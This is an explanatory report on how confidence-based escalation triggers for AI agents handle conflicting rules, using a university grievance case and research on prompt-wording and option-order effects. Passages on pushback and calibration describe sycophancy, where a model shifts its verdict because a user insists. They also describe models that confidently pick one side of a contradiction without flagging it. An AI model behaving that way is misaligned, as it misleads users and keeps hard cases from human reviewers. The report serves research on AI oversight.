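# How Wording and User Pushback Affect a Model's Confidence About Conflicting Rules

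## What does a confidence trigger assume about a rule conflict?

An AI agent is a language model that an organisation has connected to its records and software so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Organisations usually give their agents written rules, such as a staff handbook, a refund policy or a set of regulations. These rules accumulate over years, and different people revise them at different times, so some end up contradicting others. A rule conflict exists when two rules apply to the same case and give incompatible instructions, or seem to.

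An agent that meets a rule conflict can reach a verdict on what the rules require in the case and act on it, or it can escalate the case to a human. A common way to choose between the two is a confidence trigger, a rule that escalates a case when a confidence score falls below a fixed threshold. This works only if the score falls when a case is hard and stays the same when only the phrasing of the question changes. The score must also measure confidence in the right thing, and when rules conflict, it is not obvious what that is.

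### Two regulations at one university

Real rule conflicts are scarce in the research literature. In *CLASH*, As Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) at the University of South Florida cite a review of 46 studies on conflicting regulations in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. They wanted to find conflicts that already existed, which is hard partly because a collection of 1,755 clauses contains over 1.5 million pairs. Their system, also called CLASH, first retrieves pairs that might conflict, then has a language model reread each pair with the surrounding clauses. Two clauses count as contradictory if some situation falls within the scope of both and no single course of action can satisfy both.

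The team ran the system on their own university's HR regulations and on civilian personnel policies of the US Defense Department. They had four models vote on the possible contradictions, then checked the shortlist against the source documents by hand and confirmed five.

| Source | Subject | One rule | The conflicting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| USF | Discrimination reports | Policy 0-108: use the Equal Opportunity Report Form | Policy 0-007: use the Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form |
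| USF | Grievances | Regulation 10.206: employees without permanent status cannot grieve their termination | Regulation 10.213: such employees can grieve the wrongful application of a regulation |
| USF | Pay increases | Regulation 10.202: only employees in pay status receive an increase | Same regulation: employees back from unpaid leave receive the mandatory increases they missed |
| Defense Department | Performance bonuses | Volume 1404: requires a rating of Fully Successful | Volume 1405: requires Achieved Expectations, with all performance elements met |
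| Defense Department | Hiring priority | Volume 1471: the Reemployment Priority List comes before military spouses | Volume 315: select the military spouse if among the best qualified |

Suppose the university dismisses an employee who has not yet earned permanent status, which normally comes with completing a probationary period. The employee believes the university misapplied one of its own regulations in the dismissal, and asks the HR department's agent whether they can file a grievance, a formal complaint against the employer. Under Regulation 10.206, such a person "may be terminated at any time without the right to grieve such action". Under Regulation 10.213, a non-permanent employee can grieve the wrongful application of a regulation. An agent that retrieves both clauses has grounds for either answer.

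A person in HR would probably answer no. Under the University of South Florida's *Grievance Procedure* (2024), non-permanent employees have no right to grieve termination. They can complain only about non-disciplinary matters in which the university's handling of a regulation has directly affected them, and only through an informal process. An older text of the second regulation, *6C4-10.213 Grievances* (October 2003), also supports that answer. Paragraph (1)(c) contains the permission, and paragraph (1)(h), six sentences later, excludes termination from it. The verifying model in As Sami and colleagues' system read five clauses on either side of each candidate, so on the 2003 text it would have stopped one sentence short of the exclusion.

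A wider reading seems to mostly resolve this conflict, but an agent working from retrieved snippets may never get one. Some doubt remains even with all the relevant text available, because the employee can insist that the complaint concerns a misapplied regulation and not the termination itself, and the line between the two is a matter of interpretation.

### The trigger in published designs

*The Clinician's Veto* (2026), which includes a questionnaire on AI agents that prescribe drugs, defines a confidence trigger as a mechanism by which the agent halts and routes the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a defined threshold. One of its questions is who should set the threshold, and the options include the AI company, a regulator, the hospital and the clinician who will review the case.

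General-purpose designs contain the same idea. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol through which agents contact people. An agent asks for help if its confidence in the next planned action is below a preset threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it has run out of reasoning steps. In the paper's worked example, an agent repairing a web service finds two configuration files and cannot tell which one is live. Its confidence in editing either file falls below 0.8, so it sends an engineer a message with two buttons. The dismissed employee's grievance also involves a choice between two texts, but that choice requires an interpretation, which nobody can look up the way the engineer can look up which file is live.

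In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) give an example policy that bases human review on confidence. Work with a confidence below 0.70 gets full review, and work between 0.70 and 0.85 gets a spot check. Above 0.85, the operator can skip review or check a sample, but highly critical tasks get full review whatever the score. The numbers are illustrative, and whoever runs the system chooses the real thresholds. The paper also calls for a record that distinguishes an agent's principled decision not to decide from a low-confidence output, which matters a good deal when rules conflict.

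*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for developers, has the most direct version. Its template for an agent's standing instructions includes the line "Escalate to human if confidence < {threshold}", and the developer sets the threshold. Here the model has to supply the confidence value and apply the rule to itself.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) presents a formal model that shows what all of these designs rely on. The agent makes a prediction, estimates the probability p̂ that the prediction is correct, and escalates if p̂ is below a threshold τ, which depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of a human's time. The paper proves that a single best threshold exists, assuming p̂ is perfectly calibrated. When a perfectly calibrated agent assigns 80% confidence to a set of answers, 80% of them are right.

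A confidence trigger acts on one case at a time, so good calibration on average is not enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred several models' beliefs about their own accuracy from how often each model escalated. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But on individual groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low, for some loan approvals, to 27 points too high, for some decisions about toxic comments. These errors cancelled out in the average.

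### Where the number comes from

Liang and colleagues write confidence as a probability but don't specify how an agent should obtain it. The four usual methods measure different things.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is the certainty a model reports in words or numbers, for example "No, and I am 85% sure". The 85 is generated text like the rest of the answer, so anything in the prompt that influences generated text can change it.

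Answer probability comes from the machinery underneath. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers can read those probabilities directly if they make the model answer with a single token. *LoMASA* (2026), which describes a sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers, does this with multiple-choice questions. The program takes the log-probability z of each option's label and converts the set into confidences that sum to one:

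p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The constant T, called the temperature, flattens the distribution when it is above 1 and sharpens it when it is below 1. The designers choose the T that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a set of labelled examples.

Suppose the HR agent's log-probabilities are −0.3 for "no" and −1.6 for "yes". With T = 1 the confidence in "no" is 0.79, and with T = 2 it is 0.66. Under a threshold of 0.70, the agent would answer the employee at T = 1 and call a human at T = 2, although the model's log-probabilities are the same. When the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability applies only to the final answer given that reasoning. It can be close to 1 even if another run of the same model would have reasoned its way to the opposite verdict.

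To measure P(True), the model first answers a question, then receives a second prompt with the question and its answer and judges whether the answer is true. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true". This method lets the model look at a finished answer, but it adds a second prompt with its own wording.

Agreement over repeated runs can be measured without access to the model's probabilities, by running the same prompt ten times, with the usual randomness in word choice, and counting the verdicts. If eight of the ten answers are "no", the agreement is 0.8. This measures how consistently the model answers one wording of the prompt. A model that gives the same verdict all ten times could still give the opposite verdict all ten times after the prompt is paraphrased.

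No method of measuring confidence is best everywhere. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues in which stated confidence did better than token probabilities in some settings. A trigger such as "escalate below 0.8" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, because a threshold tuned on one measure has no particular meaning for another.

### Confidence in what?

Suppose the HR agent answers "no" with 90% confidence. The 90% might be its confidence about whether the rules conflict, whether one reading of the regulations is correct, or what the person in charge would decide.

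The verifier in CLASH judges whether two clauses contradict each other and marks its confidence in that verdict as high or low. An agent could be nearly certain that Regulations 10.206 and 10.213 conflict and still have no idea which one prevails. It is more dangerous for an agent to be confident in its answer but unaware of the conflict. An agent that retrieves only Regulation 10.206 answers "no" with great confidence because nothing it has read suggests a problem. Sami and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kurfalı in which models confidently picked one side even when they had the contradictory information, and did not flag the contradiction. A trigger based on confidence in the answer does not fire in such cases. Some designs instead look for the conflict directly.

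An agent can also be unsure which reading of the rules is right but confident about what the responsible human will decide, as in the grievance case. According to the University of South Florida's *Policies and Procedures*, regulations need approval from the university's Board of Trustees and the Florida Board of Governors, whereas Central Human Resources approves its own procedures. A lawyer for the employee could therefore argue that an HR procedure cannot take away what a regulation grants. An agent might reasonably give that argument a 40% chance of being right but be 95% sure that HR will say no. With a threshold of 0.70, the agent would refer the case to a human if it used the first estimate, but not if it used the second.

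The correct verdict may also be "the rules do not settle this", which *READY or Not* (2026) distinguishes from low confidence. The agents in that study sort cases into "yes", "no" and two indeterminate classes, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity, and each verdict has a separate confidence signal. An agent can therefore be highly confident that a case is indeterminate. A trigger based only on the confidence signal lets such a case through without review, as if it were resolved.

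The study compared this kind of trigger with a policy that sends every indeterminate verdict to a human, whatever the signal. Averaged over 496 settings, that policy sent 48.9% of cases to review, against 53.0% for the trigger that used the signal alone, and it needed more review in only 206 of the settings. It could need less review despite sounding stricter because each policy had its own threshold. The result is from one domain, but it weakens the easiest argument for merging the two ideas, which is that doing so saves human time.

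### What counts as a correct answer

Calibration depends on how often answers are correct, so it needs a standard of correctness. The facts are that standard for a factual question, but the grievance question has several possible standards, which can conflict.

Correctness could mean the best reading of the text. Lawyers have maxims for conflicts: the higher rule beats the lower, the specific beats the general, and the later beats the earlier. Rank does not help here, because both rules are regulations. Specificity does not clearly help either, because Regulation 10.206 is more specific about termination and Regulation 10.213 is more specific about misapplied regulations. The exclusion in the 2003 text would settle the conflict for most readers, though perhaps not for one who thinks the employee's complaint falls outside it.

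Correctness could instead mean agreement with the responsible human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the human's preference, which has the advantage that it can be recorded. In the running case there is even a definite office to ask, since the University of South Florida's *Employee / Labor Relations* page gives a contact for questions about which grievance procedure applies. Nobody further up in the grievance process would correct that office's answer, because a non-permanent employee never gets past the informal stage, although the process can end in binding arbitration for permanent staff. But Shahid and colleagues warn against treating human corrections as automatic ground truth, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed.

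The rules could also leave the question open, in which case answering either "yes" or "no" with 90% confidence is wrong.

The choice affects the threshold. *LoMASA* sets its threshold by experiment, taking the lowest one at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions in a validation set are errors. The same procedure would work for rule conflicts if someone first labelled the errors, but a panel of lawyers would label the grievance case somewhat differently from an HR office. Errors can also repeat. If fifty dismissed employees ask the same question, the agent's reading of the two regulations is right or wrong for all of them. An agent can therefore be well calibrated over a thousand assorted cases and still make the same mistake every week at 90% confidence.

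### Which changes to a prompt should matter?

Employees may word the same question differently. Imagine that one writes "Can I file a grievance over my dismissal?" and gets "no" at 0.74, while another with identical facts writes "Is a grievance open to me now that the university has dismissed me?" and gets "no" at 0.66. With a threshold of 0.70, only the second employee reaches a human. Wording is then a confound, because the operator wanted to measure how doubtful the case was but partly measured how the employee writes.

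To measure such effects, researchers compare the results of equivalent wordings, which are versions of a prompt with the same facts, rules and question. The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when the prompt changes. It means little without the noise floor, which is the share of verdicts that change when researchers rerun the identical prompt. If a paraphrase flips 9% of verdicts and a rerun flips 5%, the paraphrase accounts for about four points. The trigger treated the two employees in the example differently, but the flip rate misses this because both got "no".

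Some changes in a verdict are justified, so it helps to decide in advance which changes to the prompt should affect it. A paraphrase should not, and neither should the order in which the prompt quotes Regulations 10.206 and 10.213 or lists "yes" and "no" as options. But a fair paraphrase has to keep the meaning the same. "Laid off" is not a synonym for "dismissed" here, because layoff is a separate category in the university's rules. "Fired for misconduct" turns the case into a disciplinary one, which non-permanent employees cannot grieve at all under the 2024 University of South Florida procedure. If either phrase changes the verdict, the model may only be responding to the change in meaning.

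A new fact should often change an agent's answer. Suppose the employee adds, "My probation ended in March and nobody gave me an evaluation." Under the University of South Florida's *Probationary Employees Procedures* (2024), staff members gain permanent status by default, and with it the right to grieve adverse action, if their supervisor fails to present an evaluation before the probationary period ends. The answer should then change to "yes", and an agent that kept answering "no" would be stubborn rather than robust. Similarly, if the two boards amended Regulation 10.213 to let non-permanent employees grieve a termination that broke a regulation, an agent that saw the new text should follow it. An HR memo saying the same thing would deserve less weight because the boards approve the regulations.

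It is less clear whether the user's opinion should affect the verdict. The employee might write "I'm sure 10.213 covers me", either in the first message or as pushback, which is a user's objection to the model's answer. A model is sycophantic if it moves towards a user's view because the user holds it, and not because of new evidence. By that definition, "I'm sure" without a reason should not change the verdict, particularly as this user wants the answer to be yes. But if the employee points to a clause that the agent had not retrieved, the message contains evidence and should be treated like other new facts. And if the user is the HR officer who would have received the escalation, and "correct" means what that officer would decide, then the officer's opinion is about the best evidence there is. The proper effect on the confidence score is even less clear. An employee who objects without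 giving a reason may know something relevant that they left out of the message, so an agent that kept its "no" but became slightly less sure of it would not obviously be making a mistake.

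## Does rephrasing the question change how a model reads a rule?

Most research on how language models read rules concerns courts rather than company handbooks. American judges often settle the meaning of a disputed word in a statute or contract by considering how ordinary English speakers would understand it. They usually rely on intuition and dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, also asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", in a case where a contractor insured for landscaping work had installed an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this approach assumes there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it.

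An HR agent's task resembles the legal tests, because it applies a written text to a set of facts and usually has to answer yes or no. But the legal tests mostly involve one clause with a vague word, whereas a rule conflict involves two clauses that seem clear until someone reads them together. A model whose reading of one clause depends on how the question is phrased probably won't do better with two, and even a model that reads one clause consistently could change its answer when it has to choose between two.

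### The dispute among lawyers

This use of models became prominent with *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024), which proposed that courts consult language models about disputed contracts. Some judges stick to a contract's text because that is cheap and predictable, while others want to consider the context because that seems fairer. Arbel and Hoffman argued that models offer a middle path, since they can take in some context and estimate what the parties intended "cheaply and accurately". They tested the idea on five scenarios, with 20 machine-written paraphrases of each.

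Jonathan Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, used the same five scenarios but raised the number of paraphrases to 2,000 each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 wrote them, rewording the facts, the question and the disputed term. Choi found that the probabilities different models gave to the two possible answers varied considerably between paraphrases. This held across models, training methods and ways of extracting an answer. But Purushothama, Min and colleagues observe in *Prompting from the bench* (2026) that some of these paraphrases changed the wording quite a lot. Some of the variation could therefore be a proper response to a change in meaning.

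Brandon Waldon and four co-authors (2025) used a more adversarial method. They took Newsom's question about landscaping and another about whether pointing a gun at someone "physically restrained" them, and edited the prompts until the model gave the opposite answer. This shows that a small edit can reverse the model's answer, but because they searched for edits that worked, it doesn't measure how often an innocent rewording would.

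In *Generative Misinterpretation* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, January 2026), Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein make a broader critique. They reran examples from the proponents' own work and found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input could alter the outcome of a case. They call this the reliability gap, and compare the practice to a survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. They also describe an epistemic gap, which concerns whether the method measures the right thing at all. A method might give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing.

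The second gap matters for a confidence trigger because an HR agent can give the same verdict on the dismissed employee's grievance however the question is worded and still be wrong about what the regulations allow.

### One insurance claim, nine questions

Purushothama and colleagues ran the largest controlled test, using 138 invented insurance claims modelled on real policies. In one, Steve's policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages his car's GPS navigation system. The model has to decide whether ordinary speakers would count the GPS as an accessory, and so whether the policy covers the damage. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the US had already judged the same claims for a 2023 study by Waldon and others, about 30 per claim. They could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide", but the models could not answer "can't decide".

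The team gave each claim to 15 models and changed only the form of the final question. Two of the nine forms ask directly whether the policyholder is covered, one ending in "yes or no" and the other in "no or yes". One asks whether the policyholder is *not* covered. Four ask whether the model agrees or disagrees with a positive or negative statement. The last two offer lettered options, each in a different order.

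Here is the grievance question from the university case in three of those forms:

| Form | Question to the HR agent | Answer that means "no grievance" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | Is the employee entitled to grieve the dismissal, yes or no? | No |
| Negation | Is the employee not entitled to grieve the dismissal, yes or no? | Yes |
| Disagreement with a negation | Do you disagree with the following statement: "The employee is not entitled to grieve the dismissal", yes or no? | No |

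The regulations, facts and correct verdict are the same in each row, but the word that expresses the verdict changes. A model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question would refuse the grievance in the first and third forms and allow it in the second. The negated question is also ambiguous in ordinary English, because "no" can mean "no, they aren't entitled". Employees do ask negated questions, such as "So I can't file a grievance, then?"

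The researchers used a form of answer probability to get a verdict. They added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" as the first word of the answer, did the same for "no", and took the larger total. To check this method, they read all 1,242 answers from the base version of Llama-70B, and the first word gave the same verdict as the full text in 97% of cases. They also turned off the usual randomness in word choice, so for the 14 models they ran themselves, a flip came from the wording and not from chance. They reached the fifteenth, GPT-4, through OpenAI's servers, where the same setting reduces randomness but may not remove it.

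In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a claim, the model gave both verdicts across the nine forms. GPT-4 accounted for five of the nine exceptions.

Some models hardly responded to the facts. On the plain yes/no question, six of the 15 gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 claims, and three gave the same verdict on every claim. Purushothama and colleagues call these models stopped clocks, since they are right whenever the correct answer is the one they always give. A majority of the human participants favoured coverage in 84 claims and opposed it in the other 54.

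A model that gives the same answer to every plain question can still be sensitive to wording. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-1B, which has had extra training to follow instructions, answered "covered" to all 138 plain questions. Across the nine forms of the question, however, its verdicts split five to four on 129 of the claims, a sensitivity that rerunning the plain question would not have revealed. This is probably because the form of the question determined the verdict and the facts of the claim barely mattered.

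### How much of the effect comes from awkward questions?

A different verdict on just one of the nine forms is enough to break unanimity, so the figure of 2,061 out of 2,070 makes the inconsistency look worse than it is. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 claims, and for 63 of those 125, only one form got a different verdict. A randomly chosen form would usually have produced GPT-4's majority verdict.

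The dissenting verdicts were also concentrated in a few forms of the question. Answers to the plain yes/no question went against the model's majority verdict in 188 of the 2,070 combinations (9%), compared with 489 (24%) for the simple negated question and 1,256 (61%) for the question that asked "do you disagree" with a positive statement. This last form has no "not" in it, so the difficulty isn't limited to explicit negation.

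Rewording agreement questions also changed the answers. When the statement changed from "is covered" to "is not covered", the share of claims that Llama-70B judged to be covered changed by 44 percentage points in the base version and 46 in the instruction-tuned one. Two known weaknesses could contribute. Language models handle negation poorly, and in some settings their answers change when a prompt openly invites agreement. The experiment can't fully separate the two.

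Some of these questions may confuse people as well. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge this for disagreement with a negated statement, and cite psychological research on how hard people find multiple negations. The human participants answered only a plain question about coverage, so the study can't show how often people would have contradicted themselves across the nine forms. A model that answers a double negative wrongly may have understood the insurance policy but misread the question.

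That is a good reason not to treat all the flips as failures of legal interpretation. The agent would issue the wrong verdict whatever the cause, but an operator can fix much of the problem by turning every employee's message into one plain question before the agent considers it.

The researchers also repeated the count without the four forms that produced the most dissent: both disagreement forms, agreement with a negated statement, and one of the two lettered lists. Unanimity across the remaining five forms rose to about a third of the combinations (699 of 2,070), and for GPT-4 to two thirds of the claims (92 of 138). The five forms still include a negated question, so not all of them are harmless paraphrases.

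Agreement across wordings is a good sign only if the model's verdict also changes when the facts do. The base version of Llama-1B gave the same answer across all wordings on 109 claims, more than GPT-4 did, but it answered "covered" to every claim on the plain question.

The choice of models is probably the biggest limitation. Apart from GPT-4, the study used models with little or no training beyond the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. None of them reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers chose them because Newsom had argued that the quantity of ordinary English in the training data makes models good evidence of ordinary meaning. The results count heavily against that argument. But the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and no organisation setting up an agent in late 2026 would choose any of the 15 models studied. Purushothama and colleagues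 say that their results may underestimate what models can do.

### Is a model's reading close enough to a person's?

Consistent verdicts can still be unreasonable, so the researchers also compared the models' verdicts with those of the human participants. For each claim, they subtracted the model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered" and checked how well the difference predicted the share of people who thought the claim was covered. They report the fit as R², which is 0 if a straight-line prediction explains none of the variation between claims and 1 if it explains all of it.

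The highest R² was 0.60, for GPT-4 on the plain yes/no question. The instruction-tuned Llama-70B reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.27 on any form of the question. Wording mattered here too, since GPT-4's R² fell to 0.07 on its worst form.

The researchers measured how often GPT-4's probabilities pointed to the answer most people gave. With the best cutoff, they did so 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule that always says "covered". The 83% is somewhat generous because the researchers set the cutoff using the human answers, which an operator wouldn't have. That cutoff counted a claim as covered even when GPT-4 gave "not covered" a probability up to 25 percentage points higher than "covered". For an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2, the margin was 63 points, so a cutoff tuned on one model can't simply be reused for another.

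GPT-4 also made some errors with very high confidence. In one claim, Belinda's home insurance covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in, and the tub cracks and leaks paint through the floor. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this. GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 85 percentage points higher than "not covered". Its answer probability was therefore at least 0.85, and a trigger set at 0.80 would have let the answer through.

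In defence of the models, Arbel and Hoffman claim only that the method is good enough for many disputes in which courts now use more expensive ones. Eric Martínez provides the best numbers for that side in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025). On questions from decided American cases, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople 78% of the time, and 83% of the time when there was a clear majority. Martínez concluded that under controlled conditions models can track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do. If judges miss the ordinary meaning about as often as a model does, it seems unfair to reject the model for missing it.

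*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gives partial support from other areas of law, including negligence and consent. When the facts changed, the models it tested shifted their judgments in the same direction as laypeople, but often by too much or too little. The right direction may be enough for an agent that only needs the right verdict, but a confidence trigger also requires the right size of shift.

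Purushothama and colleagues accept that Martínez's figures are compatible with theirs. They draw the opposite conclusion because they think judges shouldn't rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no well-calibrated sign of when it is wrong. An agent that can escalate is in a better position than a judge with a chatbot because it doesn't have to settle every case. An error rate of one in six could be tolerable if most errors came with low confidence, but Belinda's claim suggests that some won't.

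Proponents are still making their case. In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman acknowledges a widespread suspicion that AI output is more plausible than reliable, but then presents *Generative Gap Filling*, a new draft with Arbel about what AI tools could do for contract law.

### What newer models do

No published study appears to have tested a 2026 model on all nine forms. The closest is a follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, on similar insurance claims with fewer forms and newly collected human answers. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 was relatively robust to prompt changes when it reasoned before answering, but that its match with human judgment was still lacking. Reasoning narrowed what *Generative Misinterpretation* calls the reliability gap, but much of the epistemic gap remained.

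Other legal tests give mixed results for reasoning models. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (Gubelmann and Hongler, 2026) tested 19 models on constitutional questions from three legal systems, in two languages. Across 196,000 evaluations, the models labelled less than 70% correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments influenced them heavily. The open-weight reasoning models did worse than some medium-sized models without reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues also cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which commercial reasoning models, asked which side should win a legal case, sometimes changed their answer when the identical prompt was run again, which is part of the noise floor rather than an effect of wording.

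*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* (2026) studies a situation closer to that of an employee writing to HR. It compares legal questions in expert language with calm and distressed lay versions. Of three frontier models, one was almost completely robust to the changes in wording, while another got significantly worse as the language moved away from the expert version. Distressed wording occasionally helped because it emphasised an important fact.

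These studies all vary the question or the case, while *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) varies the rules. Its models read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decided whether the agent had complied. The researchers reworded the policy by restructuring sentences, swapping in synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), or moving exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three people checked that each rewording kept the same obligations, scope and exceptions, along with three other features of the policy. This check on meaning was stricter than the one for Choi's paraphrases.

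Weng and colleagues also measured the noise floor, by running each identical prompt three times, and subtracted it from the flip rate. The remainder is the excess flip rate:

| Model | Noise floor | Excess flips, all equivalent rewordings | Excess flips, moved exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
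| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The first four are small, cheap models of the sort companies use for automated checks. GPT-5.6-sol is much larger, and rewording the policy flipped its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. This is the best evidence so far that a capable model can give consistent verdicts when a policy's wording changes. But it comes from one model and one fairly short policy, and the results may not carry over to a handbook with hundreds of clauses. On a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from having the fewest excess flips of the small models to having the most.

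When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the models' steadiness under rewording didn't come from ignoring the policy. The paper describes the responses to real and cosmetic changes as comparable in strength, which seems too harsh given that the cosmetic changes had a much smaller effect. It also reports that 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's flips were unreasonable, meaning that they occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewordings. Since that model's flips didn't exceed its noise floor, most of these are probably ordinary rerun noise. Noise is no better for an employee who gets a different answer on a second try, but repeated runs can average it out, whereas they can't correct for a misleading wording.

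*JudgeSense* (2026) makes the same comparison for 25 models that grade text, on tasks outside the law. In almost every case, rewording the prompt reduced agreement more than repeating it did, so the result for GPT-5.6-sol may not be typical.

Newer models may also have default answers, though weaker ones than the stopped clocks had. In *Judge AI* (2026), models acting as appeal judges followed precedent reliably when it favoured upholding the lower court's decision, but less consistently when it favoured reversal. The paper suggests this may reflect legal training text, since most real appeals fail. An HR agent with a similar default would look very stable on cases where the usual answer is right, so an operator who tested it mainly on those cases would overestimate its stability on others.

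If a model's verdict depends on how the question is worded, two employees with identical cases can get different verdicts, because each writes their own question. An unlucky phrase in the policy affects every employee with the same problem alike, since the organisation writes its policy once. Errors caused by the policy's wording are also easier to find, because the operator can reword the policy, rerun old cases and see which verdicts change.

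The effect of moving exceptions is particularly relevant to the grievance case. If an operator had gathered all the exclusions in the 2003 text of Regulation 10.213 at the top, including the one for termination, nobody's rights would have changed. But Weng and colleagues report that the same kind of edit to a safety policy changed between 3% and 9% of the small models' verdicts beyond the noise floor.

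## Does the order of the options or of the rules change the verdict?

A program can read a verdict more easily if the model picks from a fixed list, such as "A) grievance allowed, B) not allowed, C) escalate" for the grievance question. The order of the options has no bearing on what the regulations require, but in the insurance experiment, just swapping two lettered options affected the verdicts. The order of the two regulations in the prompt could also affect the verdict.

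### A preference for a letter or for a place

A model that picks option A too often may favour the label "A" or the first position in the list, and a single ordering can't show which. For example, the system in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions from scientific literature, chose D for 22 of 50 questions, but D was also the last option.

A tester can distinguish a preference for a label from a preference for a position in two steps. First, the tester reorders the texts of the options and leaves the letters in alphabetical order. A model with neither preference will keep choosing the same text. If the model being tested doesn't, the tester leaves the texts in place and changes the labels, for example by printing "C" on the first line or replacing the letters with digits. A model that prefers the label "A" will choose it on its new line, while a model that prefers the first position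 will still choose the first line.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early research. Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-30B 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four letters. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Moving the letters to different positions barely changed this imbalance, but removing them reduced it a lot. For GPT-3.5, the spread in accuracy between positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that labels were the main cause. For Falcon-7B it fell only from 28.7 to 13.7, which suggests that position mattered too. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) reported that reordering the options could reduce performance by 13% to 75%.

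*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reverses Zheng and colleagues' ranking of the two causes. It uses the qualifying exam for Ukrainian judges, with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits as labels. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time under the three kinds of label, so its aversion to the first place had little to do with the label. Its preference for the last place varied more with the label, from 31% to 48%. But the test showed only the answers, not the questions, to find out whether models could guess the correct one, so the model had less information than an HR agent would.

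When models can see the question, the position of the correct answer affects larger models much less. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every question of a general-knowledge exam at A, then at B, C and D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by up to 56.9 percentage points depending on the letter. For GPT-5.2, the largest difference was between 2.2 and 8.1 points, depending on the style of prompt. Asking models to think step by step usually reduced the effect, and it almost disappeared for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode. In Chinese, however, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when asked to think step by step, so an operator whose employees write in several languages should not test only in English.

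### Splitting the bias score

A common bias score counts how often a model chooses each letter and takes the standard deviation of the shares. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that this number mixes two behaviours. They ask each question once per rotation of the list, so that every option appears once in every place. If the model sticks to one option throughout, its answers land once on each letter and add nothing to the unevenness. All of the unevenness comes from questions on which the verdict flips, which gives an exact identity:

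bias score = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate here counts any change in the answer between rotations, and the positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the questions that flip. Neither measure requires knowing the correct answers, which makes both convenient for rule conflicts.

The verdicts in this table are invented. The column headings give the three orders of the list, and the letter in brackets is the one the model chose.

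| Dismissed employee (invented cases) | A allowed, B not allowed, C escalate | A escalate, B allowed, C not allowed | A not allowed, B escalate, C allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has permanent status | Allowed (A) | Allowed (B) | Allowed (C) |
| On probation, objects to the dismissal only | Not allowed (B) | Not allowed (C) | Not allowed (A) |
| Status missing from the file | Escalate (C) | Escalate (A) | Escalate (B) |
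| On probation, alleges a misapplied regulation | Allowed (A) | Escalate (A) | Not allowed (A) |
| On probation, also missed a pay increase | Allowed (A) | Allowed (B) | Not allowed (A) |

The verdict changes in two of the five cases, so the flip rate is 0.40. Those two cases produced six answers: five As, one B and no Cs. The shares are 0.83, 0.17 and 0, and their standard deviation is 0.36; the maximum for three options is 0.47. Multiplying the flip rate by this standard deviation gives 0.144. The shares across all fifteen answers (eight As, four Bs and three Cs) also have a standard deviation of 0.144.

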